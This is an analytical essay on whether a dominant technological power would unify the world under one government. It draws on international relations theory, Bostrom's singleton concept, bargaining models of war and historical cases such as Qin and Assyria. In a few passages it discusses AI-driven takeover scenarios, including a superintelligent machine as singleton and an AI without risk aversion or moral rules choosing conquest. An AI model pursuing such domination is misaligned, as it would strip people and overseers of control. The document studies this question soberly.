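# Would a technologically dominant power bring the whole world under one government?

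## What does the claim say, and what do its terms mean?

The world has close to two hundred independent states and no government above them. Some writers believe that a large enough technological lead would change this. They argue that if one state or group had machines or weapons far beyond everyone else's, the others could not stay independent for long, and a single governing system would replace the world's several powers. The idea of uniting the world by force is older than the technologies people now associate with it. James Burnham, an American political writer of the mid-twentieth century, thought that a world state could arise only through imperial conquest, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006). Recent versions of the claim are often about a lead in artificial intelligence.

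Much of the argument's vocabulary comes from international relations, the academic study of how states deal with one another. Scholars in that field call the present arrangement anarchy, meaning only that no authority stands above states. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Kuwait had no world police force to call and had to hope that other governments would choose to send armies. Anarchy in this sense allows a good deal of order. Embassies, trade treaties and air-traffic rules all work under it. The "English School", a group of theorists who stress this point, holds that states form a society with its own norms, some of them enforceable, even though nobody is in charge.

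Polarity is the number of great powers, meaning states so strong that all the others have to plan around them. Europe in 1914 was multipolar, with Britain, France, Germany, Russia and Austria-Hungary all great powers. The Cold War was bipolar. The system became unipolar when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 and left the United States without an equal. A unipolar world can still be anarchic, because polarity measures only strength, and the single great power may be unable or unwilling to tell the others what to do.

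*The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) follows the political scientist Michael Doyle in defining hegemony as one state's effective control over the foreign policy of another, which keeps its own government. In an empire, the dominant state also controls internal affairs, as Britain did in India. Writers often use both terms interchangeably with unipolarity, and an article in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence and foreign policy, criticises them for it. The criticism has some merit, because unipolarity refers to the number of strong states, which does not by itself determine who controls whom.

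### Degrees of control

Watson (1992), in *The Evolution of International Society*, uses a range from absolute independence to absolute empire instead of a sharp division between free and subject peoples. He divides the range into four bands. Independent states make the final decisions on both their foreign and their domestic affairs. Under hegemony, one power or a small group of powers can set the rules for relations between states but doesn't interfere in their domestic affairs. Under dominion, an outside authority partly determines how a state governs itself, though the state remains a separate entity. Empire is direct administration from a centre.

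All four existed at once in and around the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Sweden was independent and ran its own foreign and domestic affairs. Finland held free elections and had a market economy, but avoided opposing Moscow in foreign policy, which puts it somewhere near hegemony. Poland had its own government and a seat at the United Nations, but Moscow had a large say in who governed. Watson gives Soviet relations with eastern Europe as an example of dominion. Estonia, which the Soviet Union annexed in 1940, was under direct rule.

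Watson held that the bands shade into one another, like the colours of a rainbow, and that neither end of the range occurs in practice. Even independent states bend to pressure from the system around them, and even imperial governments face constraints. Watson also asked whether systems behave like a pendulum, pulled back towards the middle of the range whenever they swing far to one side. The claim about technological leads is that the system would swing to the imperial side and stay there.

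Usage is less settled for the strongest forms of control. Nexon and Wright (2007), in *What's at Stake in the American Empire Debate*, treat rule through intermediaries as characteristic of empires. The centre makes separate bargains with local rulers, and divide-and-rule replaces the balance of power. On their view, British rule through the Indian princes, which Watson lists under dominion, was typical of empire. The simplest definition of empire that covers both usages is one state's rule over other peoples' internal affairs and foreign policy, whether through its own officials or local ones.

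The claim also depends on how much of the world a ruler must hold. Kaufman and colleagues count a system as hierarchic once a single unit dominates most of it. A stricter threshold would exclude even Rome, which had the Parthian Empire on one frontier and the German tribes on another. "Most" is a sensible threshold for historical work, but it is too low for this question, which is about the whole world.

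### World government and the singleton

A world government would be one political authority over all of humankind. None has ever existed. The United Nations comes close, with a charter, a council and a staff, but it cannot tax anyone and has no army of its own. The legal scholar Richard Falk, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, said a world government would need at least compulsory settlement of disputes under law, disarmament of the separate states, a global legislature that can enforce its decisions, and some central leadership. The political theorist Alexander Wendt requires a worldwide monopoly on the *legitimate* use of organised violence. A conqueror who disarmed everybody would not meet Wendt's definition if the conquered never accepted the conqueror's right to rule.

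The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced a wider term, the singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Its main powers are the ability to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and the ability to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

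The definition does not specify what kind of agency a singleton is. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom even counts a moral code, if everyone follows it and reliably enforces it on one another. A singleton also does not have to be uniform inside. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democratic state, where millions of people pursue their own aims under an authority that none of them can overthrow.

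A singleton need not look like a government. Bostrom imagines a machine that enforces a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise stays almost undetectable. Every present-day country might keep its flag, parliament and tax office. A world government, in turn, need not be a singleton. Bostrom treats world government as one type of singleton, but one too weak to stop a large province from seceding and arming itself would lack the first of the two powers. An Earth-wide government would also fail to qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. Evidence that a lead produces a singleton therefore does not necessarily show that it produces a world government.

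A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to make complete world domination possible. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, adds that what gives such an advantage depends on the circumstances. A technology that could have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that purpose today. The entry also warns that domination may be much harder to achieve than the ability to threaten destruction.

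A lead in capability, the ability to dominate and actual government are three different things. A state has a lead in capability when its laboratories, factories and arsenals are better than those of other states. Its ability to dominate those states depends just as much on what they can hide, defend or destroy in return. Governing them means collecting taxes, judging disputes and policing streets every day, among people who may hate being ruled by it. A state with a few hundred nuclear warheads could wreck almost any country on earth and still be unable to collect a tax there.

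### The claim in five steps

Spelled out, the road from a technological lead to a single government has five steps.

1. A large lead arises: one state or group gets far ahead of everyone else in the technologies that matter for power.
2. The lead lasts long enough to use. Diffusion works against it, meaning the spread of a technology from its first users to others by trade, copying, theft or independent discovery.
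3. It overcomes resistance and retaliation. Weaker states may balance, which means that they arm, copy the leader or form alliances to stop it from dominating. They may start a preventive war, attacking now because they expect to be relatively weaker later. Some have a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack, and the leader would need a way round it, perhaps through counterforce (an attack on the nuclear forces themselves). The leader's task is easier if many states bandwagon, that is, side with the stronger power.
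4. The holder of the lead chooses to rule.
5. The rule endures.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps has a probability of 0.8 once the earlier ones have happened. The probability of all five happening is then 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the outcome is unlikely even though each step is likely. For the whole chain to have a probability of 0.8, each step would need a probability of about 0.96.

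People tend to overestimate the chance that every event in a series will happen. *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) describes an experiment in which subjects could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 per cent red, with the marble put back after each draw. Most preferred the seven draws, although their chance of winning was 0.48, compared with 0.5 for the single draw. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to people starting from the probability of the single event and adjusting too little. They thought the bias especially important in planning, where a project succeeds only if every stage does. A story about world conquest likewise comes true only if every step in it happens.

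### Where the multiplication misleads

The product is right only if each number is the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. Numbers assigned to each step on its own can be far from those conditional probabilities. *A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) gives the formal rule that the probability of A and B together is P(A) × P(B given A), so if A makes B more likely, multiplying P(A) by P(B) gives too low a figure.

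The effect can be large. For example, every step might depend on one fact about the new technology, such as whether each advance speeds up the next. There might be a 0.8 chance that it does, which would give every step a probability of 0.95, and a 0.2 chance that it does not, which would give every step a probability of 0.2. Each step taken alone would still have a probability of 0.8, but the whole chain would have a probability of about 0.62, nearly double the earlier figure.

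In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had treated the race as six stages with even odds at each. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), which also multiplies many conditional probabilities, cites his forecast as a caution, because a candidate who had survived five stages probably had better than even odds at the sixth. Likewise, a power that had already held its lead for years and broken all armed resistance would be more likely than an average power to complete the remaining steps. But success at one step can also make a later step less likely. A lead so large that ruling would be easy might remove the fear of rivals that gave its holder a reason to rule.

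*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2022), which makes a many-premise argument on a different question, lists two more hazards of multiplying probabilities. First, the result depends on how many steps the argument is divided into, because people hesitate to call anything 0.98 likely. If someone split each of the five steps in two and readers still gave each part 0.8, the total would fall from 0.33 to 0.11 with no new information. Second, a conclusion can be true even if some premises are false. Weaker states might join the leader voluntarily, with no resistance to overcome. If that happened in a fifth of the cases where at least one of the five steps fails, the total would rise from 0.33 to about 0.46.

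None of this is a reason to abandon the multiplication. Carlsmith notes that reducing an argument to very few premises can hide how many things have to go right. Adding up alternative routes can also mislead, because small overestimates accumulate, as the forum writer TFD observes in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*. Ten separate routes with a probability of 0.1 each sum to certainty, which is a reason to doubt the ten estimates.

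### Strong and weak versions

How much of the chain a proponent has to defend depends on the exact wording. "If one power gained an overwhelming lead, the world of many powers would end" assumes the first step. The other four, at 0.8 each, multiply to 0.41. If "overwhelming" means a decisive strategic advantage, the lead is by definition enough for world domination, so the claim also assumes that the lead lasts and that resistance is defeated. Only the choice to rule and the endurance of the rule remain, at 0.64 together. The claim is now almost twice as probable as the full chain without any new evidence about the world, because the difficulty has moved to whether such a lead can exist.

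The strong version of the claim is that a large technological lead makes world unification inevitable, whatever anyone intends. A leading power that could have ruled the world but declined would be a counterexample, unless the proponent could show that someone less restrained was bound to take the same opportunity later. A weaker version is that a large lead makes unification more likely than it would otherwise be. This is much easier to defend but may not be very informative, since it would be true even if the lead only raised the probability of unification from 0.02 to 0.10, which would still leave it unlikely.

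In another weak version of the claim, the leader becomes a hegemon, controlling other countries' foreign policy while they continue to govern themselves. That would end the multipolar world without creating a world government. Whether it would create a singleton depends on how tight the control is. A hegemon that could stop any rival from arming and decide who held which territory, and on what terms, would come close to meeting Bostrom's definition even if it governed hardly any country but its own.

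Bostrom's position in the 2005 essay is milder than the strong version. His "singleton hypothesis" is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, by any route and with no deadline, and he judges it "more likely true than not". He calls a singleton only a plausible outcome when one agency gains a decisive lead through a technological breakthrough.

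## Why might a decisive lead end a world of many powers?

Bostrom makes the central argument in a 2005 essay. A breakthrough in artificial intelligence or molecular nanotechnology (building materials and machines atom by atom) could give one agency a decisive lead. That agency could then use its superiority to stop everyone else from catching up, especially in the technologies on which its own security depends.

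Technological leads normally shrink because others copy the technology, but the leader in Bostrom's scenario uses its lead to prevent copying. For example, a country that could shoot down any missile and detect any weapons laboratory could destroy only the plants where other countries tried to build a missile shield or a detector, and leave their farming, medicine and film-making alone. It would not need to annex anybody to have one of the two powers that define a singleton, the ability to prevent threats to its supremacy.

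A leader also needs a reason to unite the world under one government. Bostrom lists coordination problems that a singleton could solve. In a coordination problem, each party does what is sensible for itself, the result is bad for all of them, and no higher authority can enforce an agreement. Arms races, the plainest case, are expensive even when no war follows, and with future weapons they could end in human extinction. Space colonization may be another case. Bostrom cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which rival colonists, with no singleton to restrain them, race outwards and burn up resources they might have shared. Bostrom also lists unrestrained evolutionary competition, which might favour ways of life that nobody would choose, and extreme inequality, where a state or a single person with a decisive technological advantage harms everyone else or takes an enormous share of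 the world's resources.

These are reasons for humanity to want a good singleton, but not all of them are reasons for the leader to want one. Inequality gives the leader no such reason, since the leader is the source of that danger. The leader may still want a singleton to end an arms race, especially if its lead is narrow, because staying ahead costs money every year and one failure could be fatal. A leader so far ahead that it can relax has less to gain from ending the race.

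The list may matter more for its effect on other states. Bostrom thinks broad support for a singleton could develop if the problems become more pressing, and that a catastrophe such as a war with weapons of mass destruction could speed this up. The League of Nations and the United Nations both came out of world wars. A leader that offered to end an arms race might therefore find willing followers, though they would be taking a large risk. When one state among many goes bad, the others can overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better example, but a bad singleton would have no outside rivals to do any of this.

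### When conquest pays

Bostrom's argument doesn't settle how far a leader would expand. In *War and Change in World Politics*, the political scientist Robert Gilpin (1981) argued that a state extends its territory, political influence or hold on the world economy until the next step costs at least as much as it brings in. On his account, governments provide protection in return for revenue, and they extend it to more territory as long as doing so is profitable. Some territory brings only indirect benefits. Britain valued Egypt in the nineteenth century because controlling it protected the route to India.

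In Gilpin's account, technology matters mostly because it changes the cost of controlling distant territory. A state's power weakens with distance from home, a decline that the economist Kenneth Boulding called the loss-of-strength gradient. Better transport slows this decline. Most early empires grew up along rivers and seas, where moving soldiers and grain was cheap. Gilpin argues that good horses let the Mongols and the Arabs use the steppe and the desert as other empires used the sea. Faster communication also helps rulers supervise distant governors and put down revolts.

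Weapons also affect whether conquest is worthwhile. Gilpin calls the offence superior when a territory is worth more than the resources needed to take it, so the balance depends on the territory's value as well as on weapons. In the first millennium BC, the Assyrians combined iron weapons, siege machines and horseback riding with better organisation, which made unifying the Near East attractive to them. Stronger fortifications in the later Middle Ages helped small feudal territories survive, until gunpowder and artillery favoured larger states again.

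Suppose the world has twelve provinces, each of which would yield a conqueror 10 a year. The first costs 2 a year to take and hold, the second 4, the third 6 and so on, because each is farther away and harder to supervise. The conqueror stops at the fifth province, which costs as much as it yields. If a new technology halves every cost, the conqueror stops at the tenth. The conqueror would take all twelve only if costs fell to about 42 per cent of their original level. Better technology therefore enlarges the empire, but the empire covers the whole world only if even the most expensive province yields at least as much as it costs.

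Gilpin did not think that expansion normally goes that far. In the chapter *Growth and Expansion* (1981), he writes that if a state's control rose in step with its power, it would eventually create a "universal imperium", but that this has not happened because costs rise and returns fall. Distance and terrain contribute to this, other states form alliances against the expanding power, and provincial groups come to believe that they would do better on their own. Administration also becomes a burden, and the historian Mark Elvin, whom Gilpin cites, suggested that the costs of empire tend to grow geometrically with size while its resources grow only arithmetically. According to the next chapter, *Equilibrium and Decline*, the cost of maintaining the state's position tends to rise faster than the means to pay for it, even after expansion stops.

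A decisive lead could weaken several of these brakes at once. Fast transport would make distance less of an obstacle, and automated surveillance might make administration less costly. But the lead would not necessarily make conquest more valuable. Gilpin argued that an agrarian state grew richer mainly by taking more land, whereas an industrial state can grow by investing at home and profit from foreigners through trade. He thought this was one reason why Britain and then the United States organised the world economy instead of ruling the world. He also thought the change could be reversed, and expected ambitious states to try conquest if it became profitable again.

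These arguments assume that governments can correctly weigh the costs and gains of expansion. *Myths of Empire* argues that statesmen have repeatedly exaggerated the gains and the odds of success, and underrated the costs. Catherine the Great held that whatever stops growing begins to rot. A leader who believes that will keep expanding past the point where a state would stop in Gilpin's model. Such mistakes make an attempt at world rule more likely, but they also mean that the ruler would hold provinces at a loss.

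### Why the others may fail to unite

Gilpin's costs include opposing alliances, but these hinder the leader only if they form. Theorists of collective action doubt that they will form reliably, because protection from a would-be world ruler is a collective good, which a state enjoys whether or not it helped provide it.

Suppose ten weaker states each value their independence at 10. A state that resists the leader loses 2 and raises the chance of stopping the leader by 0.1. If all ten resist, they are sure to succeed, and each is better off by 8 than if none did. But each state gains only 0.1 × 10 = 1 from its own contribution, which is less than the 2 it loses, because most of the benefit goes to the other nine. Each government therefore does best by leaving the fighting to the rest, and if they all do so, nobody resists.

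Kaufman and colleagues describe further problems that real coalitions face. Distant states can hope that the leading power's neighbours will resist it for them. The neighbours, facing overwhelming force, may prefer a mild hegemony to annihilation. Old quarrels make cooperation harder. When several powers have ambitions, it is hard to tell which is the real danger, and stopping one may help another to dominate. A clever leader makes these problems worse by offering separate deals to the states most tempted to stay out of the coalition, or by bribing their officials. Even a government that wants to arm may meet opposition at home, since the necessary reforms usually leave some powerful people worse off.

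The problem is smaller when the threatened states are few and large. If there were only two, and each could raise the chance of success by 0.5, each would gain 5 by joining and still give up only 2, so both would join. States bordering the leader also have more at stake than distant ones. Some states fight even without a coalition. Fearon suggests in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that a small country may choose a losing war against a large one to gain a reputation for being hard to subjugate, and mentions Finland against the Soviet Union.

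### A lead that is about to fade

War is wasteful even for the winner, so a leader that could win one still needs a reason to start it. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) sets out this puzzle with a simple bargain. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, the leader would win a war with probability 0.9, and fighting would destroy a fifth of the value. The leader can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from war, and its rival 0.08. If the rival hands over 0.72 instead, the leader gets as much as it would by fighting, and the rival keeps 0.28, which includes the 0.2 that war would have destroyed. When both sides know the odds, the weaker one should always prefer to concede.

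States sometimes fight because they do not know the odds. Fearon recounts that in 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a good plan, but Russia would not have believed Japan if it had merely claimed to be stronger than it looked, and explaining the plan would have spoiled it. A state with a secret weapon has the same problem. Its rivals refuse to concede to a strength they cannot see, and showing them the weapon helps them counter it.

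The other difficulty, which Fearon calls a commitment problem, is more troubling because it remains even when neither state has secrets. Two states would both prefer a particular bargain to war, but one will have an incentive to break it later, and under anarchy no authority can enforce the bargain.

Consider a leader whose advantage is temporary. This year's stakes are worth 1 and so are next year's. The leader would win a war with probability 0.9 this year, but its rival is catching up, and next year the leader's chance will be only 0.5. War costs the leader 0.2 and settles matters for good, so a victory this year brings both years' stakes. Fighting now is worth

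2 × 0.9 − 0.2 = 1.6.

To buy peace this year, the most the rival can do is hand over everything, which is worth 1. Next year it need offer only what the leader could then get by fighting, 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + (0.5 − 0.2) = 1.3,

and the leader fights.

A better bargain exists for both of them. If war also reduces the rival's payoff by 0.2, the rival can expect 2 × 0.1 − 0.2 = 0 from fighting now, so it would settle for 0.3 and leave the leader 1.7. To keep that bargain, the rival would have to give up 0.7 of next year's stakes, but by then it will be stronger and have no reason to give up more than 0.3. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes this as a guarantee that both states want but know to be worthless. The strong side, in Powell's words, acts to "lock in a higher payoff while it still has the chance".

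This result depends on the numbers chosen. If the leader's chance of winning fell only to 0.85, waiting would be worth up to 1.65 and the leader would keep the peace. Powell finds more generally that the shift in power has to be large and quick to give the leader a reason to fight. The example also assumes that the rival makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer next year. If the leader makes that offer instead, it can demand 0.7, since the rival could expect only 0.3 from war. Waiting is then worth up to 1.7, so the leader no longer has a reason to fight.

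Retaliation can have the same effect. If it raises the leader's war losses from 0.2 to 1.5, fighting yields only 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.3. If the rival still hands over this year's stakes, waiting yields at least 1, because the leader can decline to fight next year. The leader therefore waits. The rival could offer much less, since the leader would prefer any deal worth more than 0.3 to war.

A longer future makes retaliation less of a deterrent. Suppose the stakes recur for ten years, and the leader's chance of winning is 0.5 from the second year on. If war does 1.5 in damage to the leader, fighting now yields 10 × 0.9 − 1.5 = 7.5, while waiting yields at most 1 + (9 × 0.5 − 1.5) = 4. The retaliation that kept the peace over two years is therefore no longer enough, and it would have to do about 8 in damage to deter the leader. Nuclear retaliation might well do that much, because a destroyed society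 also loses all its later years, so the damage grows with the length of the future at stake.

The commitment problem gives a leader a reason to attack only if it expects to lose ground. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) points out that in the models of Fearon and Powell, a rising state does not start wars because it gains by waiting. A leader whose advantage is still growing should therefore wait, while those falling behind are tempted to attack. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* sees this danger in a race for superintelligent AI. The commitment problem thus fits poorly with Bostrom's argument, because a leader that can already stop others from catching up has no fading lead to worry about.

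A fading lead does not have to end in war either. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) uses a model without secrets to show that shifts in power never cause war if states can negotiate over the things that make them powerful. States have accepted demilitarised zones and given up arms programmes for this reason. In the two-year example, the rival could agree to limits that keep the leader's chance of winning at 0.8 or above, so the leader would have no reason to attack. But if the leader policed permanent limits on advanced research in every state, it would have gained by treaty the power over rivals that Bostrom describes.

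Powell adds a separate motive for war that requires no shift in power: a state must spend on deterrence every year. If deterring rivals costs 0.1 a year for thirty years, the total is 3, so a war with an expected cost of 2 that permanently removed the threat might look like a saving.

### Waltz and the logic of balancing

Kenneth Waltz, the American theorist who did most to make balancing a central idea of international relations, thought that dominance brings about its own end. He argued that states have to protect themselves because there is no government above them. A state that gets far ahead endangers the others even if it means no harm now, because its intentions can change, and by then nobody may be able to stop it. The others therefore balance against it, copying its institutions as well as its weapons. Kaufman and colleagues quote Waltz as saying that "hegemony leads to balance"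 and has done so "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". He called American dominance after the Cold War unnatural.

Defenders of this view respond to the free-rider problem by predicting that the strongest states and those nearest the threat will balance, and that only the weakest and most exposed will bandwagon. They can also point out that Europe's balance survived partly because Russia and the United States, powers on its margins, intervened against whichever state was about to dominate the centre. But in a contest for the whole planet, there would be no outside power to intervene.

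The premodern cases that Kaufman and colleagues collected, many of which ended in hegemony, count against Waltz's claim as a universal law, but it could still hold as a tendency. It is harder to say whether balancing works against a lead in *technology*. An alliance combines its members' forces, which helps against a state with twice as many soldiers as any other, but helps much less against one whose weapons the allies cannot detect or shoot down. If the leader can find and sink the allies' submarines, combining ten fleets only gives it more targets. Against a wide technological lead, the allies have to rely on copying the leader's technology, which takes time, and a leader that can disrupt their laboratories may not give them that time.

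Some theorists, following Stephen Walt, hold that states balance against threats more than against power itself. On this view, a strong state may never face a coalition if it leaves its neighbours alone, but it will if it begins to annex them. This helps explain why a dominant state can go unopposed for years. It also gives that state a reason for restraint, since trying to rule the others would unite them against it.

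### Concessions instead of government

A leader might leave other governments in place even if they could not resist it. In Powell's one-period bargain, the leader collects 0.72 without fighting or having to govern anyone. The losers keep their own officials, police their own streets and pay for their own schools.

If the leader in the twelve-province example can get 7 of each province's 10 through trade terms and other concessions, at no cost beyond a credible threat, direct rule would bring in only 3 more per province. With the original costs of 2, 4, 6 and so on, the leader would annex only one province. With those costs halved, it would annex three, compared with ten in the earlier calculation. The more a leader can extract by bargaining, the less it gains from ruling directly, so a technology that makes its threats more convincing may reduce its interest in ruling.

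The likely result would be hegemony, one of the weaker versions of the claim that a dominant power would unite the world under one government. Gilpin describes British and American leadership as a trade in which the dominant state supplied security, a key currency and rules for commerce, and gained more from them than they cost. Other states complied partly because the leader imposed its will and partly because they benefited too.

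### Where the two sides really differ

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Waltz's argument requires other states to catch up before the leader can stop them. The commitment problem arises when a leader is ahead but losing ground and cannot secure its position by agreement. Bostrom's argument requires a lead large enough to sustain itself. One technology could create each of these conditions at different times within a few years, so knowing who is ahead at a given moment does little to settle the disagreement.

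It also matters whether conquests strengthen the conqueror. Kaufman and colleagues report that some scholars argue modern conquests cost more to maintain than they bring in, while others argue they can still be profitable. If they are profitable, each victory makes the next one easier, and a coalition that hesitates faces a harder task every year. A coalition can act more slowly if conquests drain the conqueror.

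The decision also depends on the leader's attitude to risk. The calculations above value a gamble at its average outcome, which few governments do. In the two-year example, defeat leaves the leader with −0.2. If it dreads defeat enough to count it as worse than −3.2, it will prefer a certain 1.3 to a 90 per cent chance of 1.8. In the reader discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a guide to Bostrom's later book on AI, a commenter called Larks applies Bostrom's point about risk aversion to the early nuclear age. The United States would probably have refused a gamble with even odds of world hegemony or destruction. An AI with no aversion to risk and no moral rules against such an act might accept, so the case for conquest is stronger if people do not make the decision.

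Whether the leader settles for concessions or imposes its rule may depend most on what it has to prevent. If a rival could threaten it only by building enormous factories, the leader could watch for them with satellites and a few inspectors, and every country could keep its own laws. If a dozen people in a rented building could pose the same threat, a promise from their government would mean little, because the government might not know about them. The leader would have to watch the buildings itself or make every government do so on its behalf, and either would mean controlling how other countries run their internal affairs.

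## How often have many states come under one ruler?

Waltz's claim that hegemony leads to balance is about all of history, but most of the evidence for it comes from Europe since about 1500, where no state ever conquered all the rest. Theorists developed the idea to explain that record, so it can't show whether the idea holds elsewhere. Kaufman and colleagues therefore collected eight case studies of premodern and non-European systems. They cover Assyria and its neighbours from 900 to 600 BC, the Greek cities facing Persia, the Greek kingdoms around 200 BC, Rome's constitution and expansion, India up to 232 BC, ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

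The study tested outcomes and behaviour separately. This was generous to the theory, which could be wrong about outcomes and still be right about what states try to do. A system was in balance if it had two or more great powers, and hierarchic if one unit dominated most of it. An alliance counted as balancing only if its members meant to check the state that might dominate the whole system. Arming, reforming or copying the leader at home also counted as balancing. A king who joined the strongest power to take revenge on a neighbour was bandwagoning.

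Balance-of-power theory did badly at predicting outcomes. Kaufman and colleagues write that "the brute outcome over and over again is hegemony, not balance". They also compared the cases with a larger database covering most of known international history and found no general tendency towards balance. Daniel Nexon, a political scientist who reviewed four books on the subject in 2009, came to a similar view in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. He concluded that the stronger versions of the theory could not be reconciled with the evidence. A weak version might be, but only if it dropped the claim that the pressures Waltz described produce balanced systems.

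An older count seems to offer even less support for a lasting balance of power. The historian Carroll Quigley listed sixteen civilizations and, for all but the West, named the great empire in which each culminated, such as the Han in China, the Romans in the classical world and the Inca in the Andes. Wilkinson (1996), in *World-Economic Theories and Problems*, reproduces the table and argues that civilizations cycle between a system of states and a universal empire. Fifteen out of sixteen is weaker evidence than it appears, because Quigley treated a culminating empire as a normal stage of a civilization and so was looking for one in each case. Some entries are also doubtful. Carthage, listed as the Canaanite empire, never ruled the Canaanite homeland, and archaeologists do not know whether the Indus cities around Harappa had a common government.

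Neither count measures how often many states become one. Korea and Vietnam accepted the Ming emperor's higher rank for long periods but kept their own kings, and under the 2007 rules such a system can count as hierarchic. A "system" can also be a single region, and the record contains many regional unifications but no global one. In AD 100, for example, one emperor ruled most of China and another ruled the whole Mediterranean coast, with the Parthians in between, so the world still had several great powers.

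### How Qin conquered its rivals

China before 221 BC is the clearest case of a balance of power that collapsed completely. By the fourth century BC, seven large states had survived centuries of war. They exchanged envoys, made and broke alliances and copied one another's armies, much as European states did later. Qin, on the western frontier, had been one of the weaker states and had lost land to its neighbour Wei.

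Balancing worked at first. Wei was the first of the seven states to reform its government thoroughly, and it dominated the centre of the system until Qi, the large state on the east coast, defeated it twice, in about 353 and 341 BC. Qin used those years to copy Wei's reforms and go further. From 356 BC its minister Shang Yang registered households, made groups of families answer for one another's crimes, and gave farmers land in return for tax and military service. Soldiers rose in rank according to how many enemies they killed. Appointed magistrates replaced hereditary lords in the counties. Qin could now put a far larger share of its people into its army, and do the same with the people it conquered.

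Victoria Hui, who wrote the China chapter in the 2007 book, calls such measures self-strengthening reforms. She pairs them with a second cause, divide-and-conquer diplomacy. Qin's rivals formed coalitions against it. One failed in 318 BC, but another broke through Qin's main mountain pass in 296 BC and forced Qin to return territory. Qin usually responded by making one member a separate offer. In 313 BC its envoy promised the southern state of Chu a large tract of land if it broke with Qi. After Chu did so, the envoy said the offer had been for only a hundredth as much land. Chu attacked Qin in anger and lost.

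A coalition did the most damage to the balance of power. Qi alarmed the other states by annexing the smaller state of Song in 286 BC. Two years later, four of them joined Qin in invading Qi, Qin's strongest rival, and nearly destroyed it.

Qin then began befriending distant states while attacking near ones. Zhao was its strongest remaining rival. Qin's agents spread rumours that helped to get Zhao's cautious general replaced, and in 260 BC Qin trapped and destroyed Zhao's main army at Changping. Even then, Wei and Chu came to Zhao's rescue and broke Qin's siege of its capital in 257 BC. Qin took the six remaining states one at a time between 230 and 221 BC, nearest first. Qi, the farthest, had stayed out of the fighting for decades, partly because Qin was bribing its ministers, and it surrendered almost without a battle.

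Technology had little to do with Qin's victory. All seven states had crossbows, mass infantry and iron tools. Qin's advantage was how much it could get out of its population and how well it kept its enemies from uniting. The conquest also took more than a century after Shang Yang's reforms, and Qin suffered serious defeats on the way, so its victory was not inevitable.

### Assyria and Rome

Assyria, in what is now northern Iraq, also faced a coalition early on. In 853 BC, about a dozen kings led by Damascus, including Ahab of Israel, fought the Assyrian king Shalmaneser III at Qarqar. He claimed a great victory but went no further that year, and the allies faced him several more times over the next decade. The alliance fell apart after a usurper took the throne of Damascus, and by 841 BC Israel was paying tribute to Assyria.

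Internal trouble then weakened Assyria for two generations. Tiglath-Pileser III, who took power in 745 BC, appointed governors to rule conquered lands that earlier kings had mostly left to tribute-paying rulers, and he built up a standing army that drew on the peoples he defeated. He also deported whole populations, which broke up resistance and moved labour to where he wanted it. Each conquest now supplied far more of the men and resources for the next than before.

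Tiglath-Pileser's neighbours did not unite against him as they had against Assyria at Qarqar. When Damascus and Israel attacked the small kingdom of Judah in the 730s, probably to force it into an alliance against Assyria, Judah's king sent Tiglath-Pileser silver and gold and asked for help. Assyria destroyed Damascus in 732 BC and Israel about ten years later, which removed two of the states between Assyria and Egypt. Judah's choice is the one collective action theory predicts, and it made sense from Judah's point of view. Damascus and Israel were an immediate threat, Assyria was far away, and submission kept Judah's king on the throne.

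Assyria conquered Egypt in 671 BC. It had more trouble with Babylon, which rebelled repeatedly. In 612 BC the Babylonians and the Medes, a people from the Iranian highlands on the edge of the old system, sacked the Assyrian capital, Nineveh. Their coalition brought Assyria down, which supports the case for balancing, but it came more than a century after Tiglath-Pileser's reforms and too late for the states Assyria had already absorbed. Persia soon conquered both the Babylonians and the Medes and built a larger empire than Assyria's.

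Rome's rise in the eastern Mediterranean began around 201 BC, when two smaller states, Rhodes and Pergamum, asked it for help against the kings of Macedon and Syria, who were moving against the possessions of a weakened Egypt. Rome was farther away than either king, but it was stronger and proved the greater danger. Its armies beat Macedon in 197 BC and Syria a few years later. By 146 BC Macedonia was a Roman province and no Greek state could act against Rome's wishes.

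Qin and Rome were also both marcher states. *The Rise and Decline of U.S. Hegemony In Evolutionary Perspective* (Chase-Dunn and Zhai, 2025) uses this term for a recurring type of power, one on the edge of an old core region that conquers the richer states at its centre. Qin lay at the western edge of the Chinese system and Rome to the west of the Greek one. A frontier state has fewer enemies behind it, and other states may not take it seriously until late.

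### Why nobody unified Europe

The Habsburgs, Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler each frightened most of Europe, and each failed to bring it under one ruler. Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, report that the great powers systematically allied against land powers that were approaching hegemony in Europe, but not against leading land powers that were weaker.

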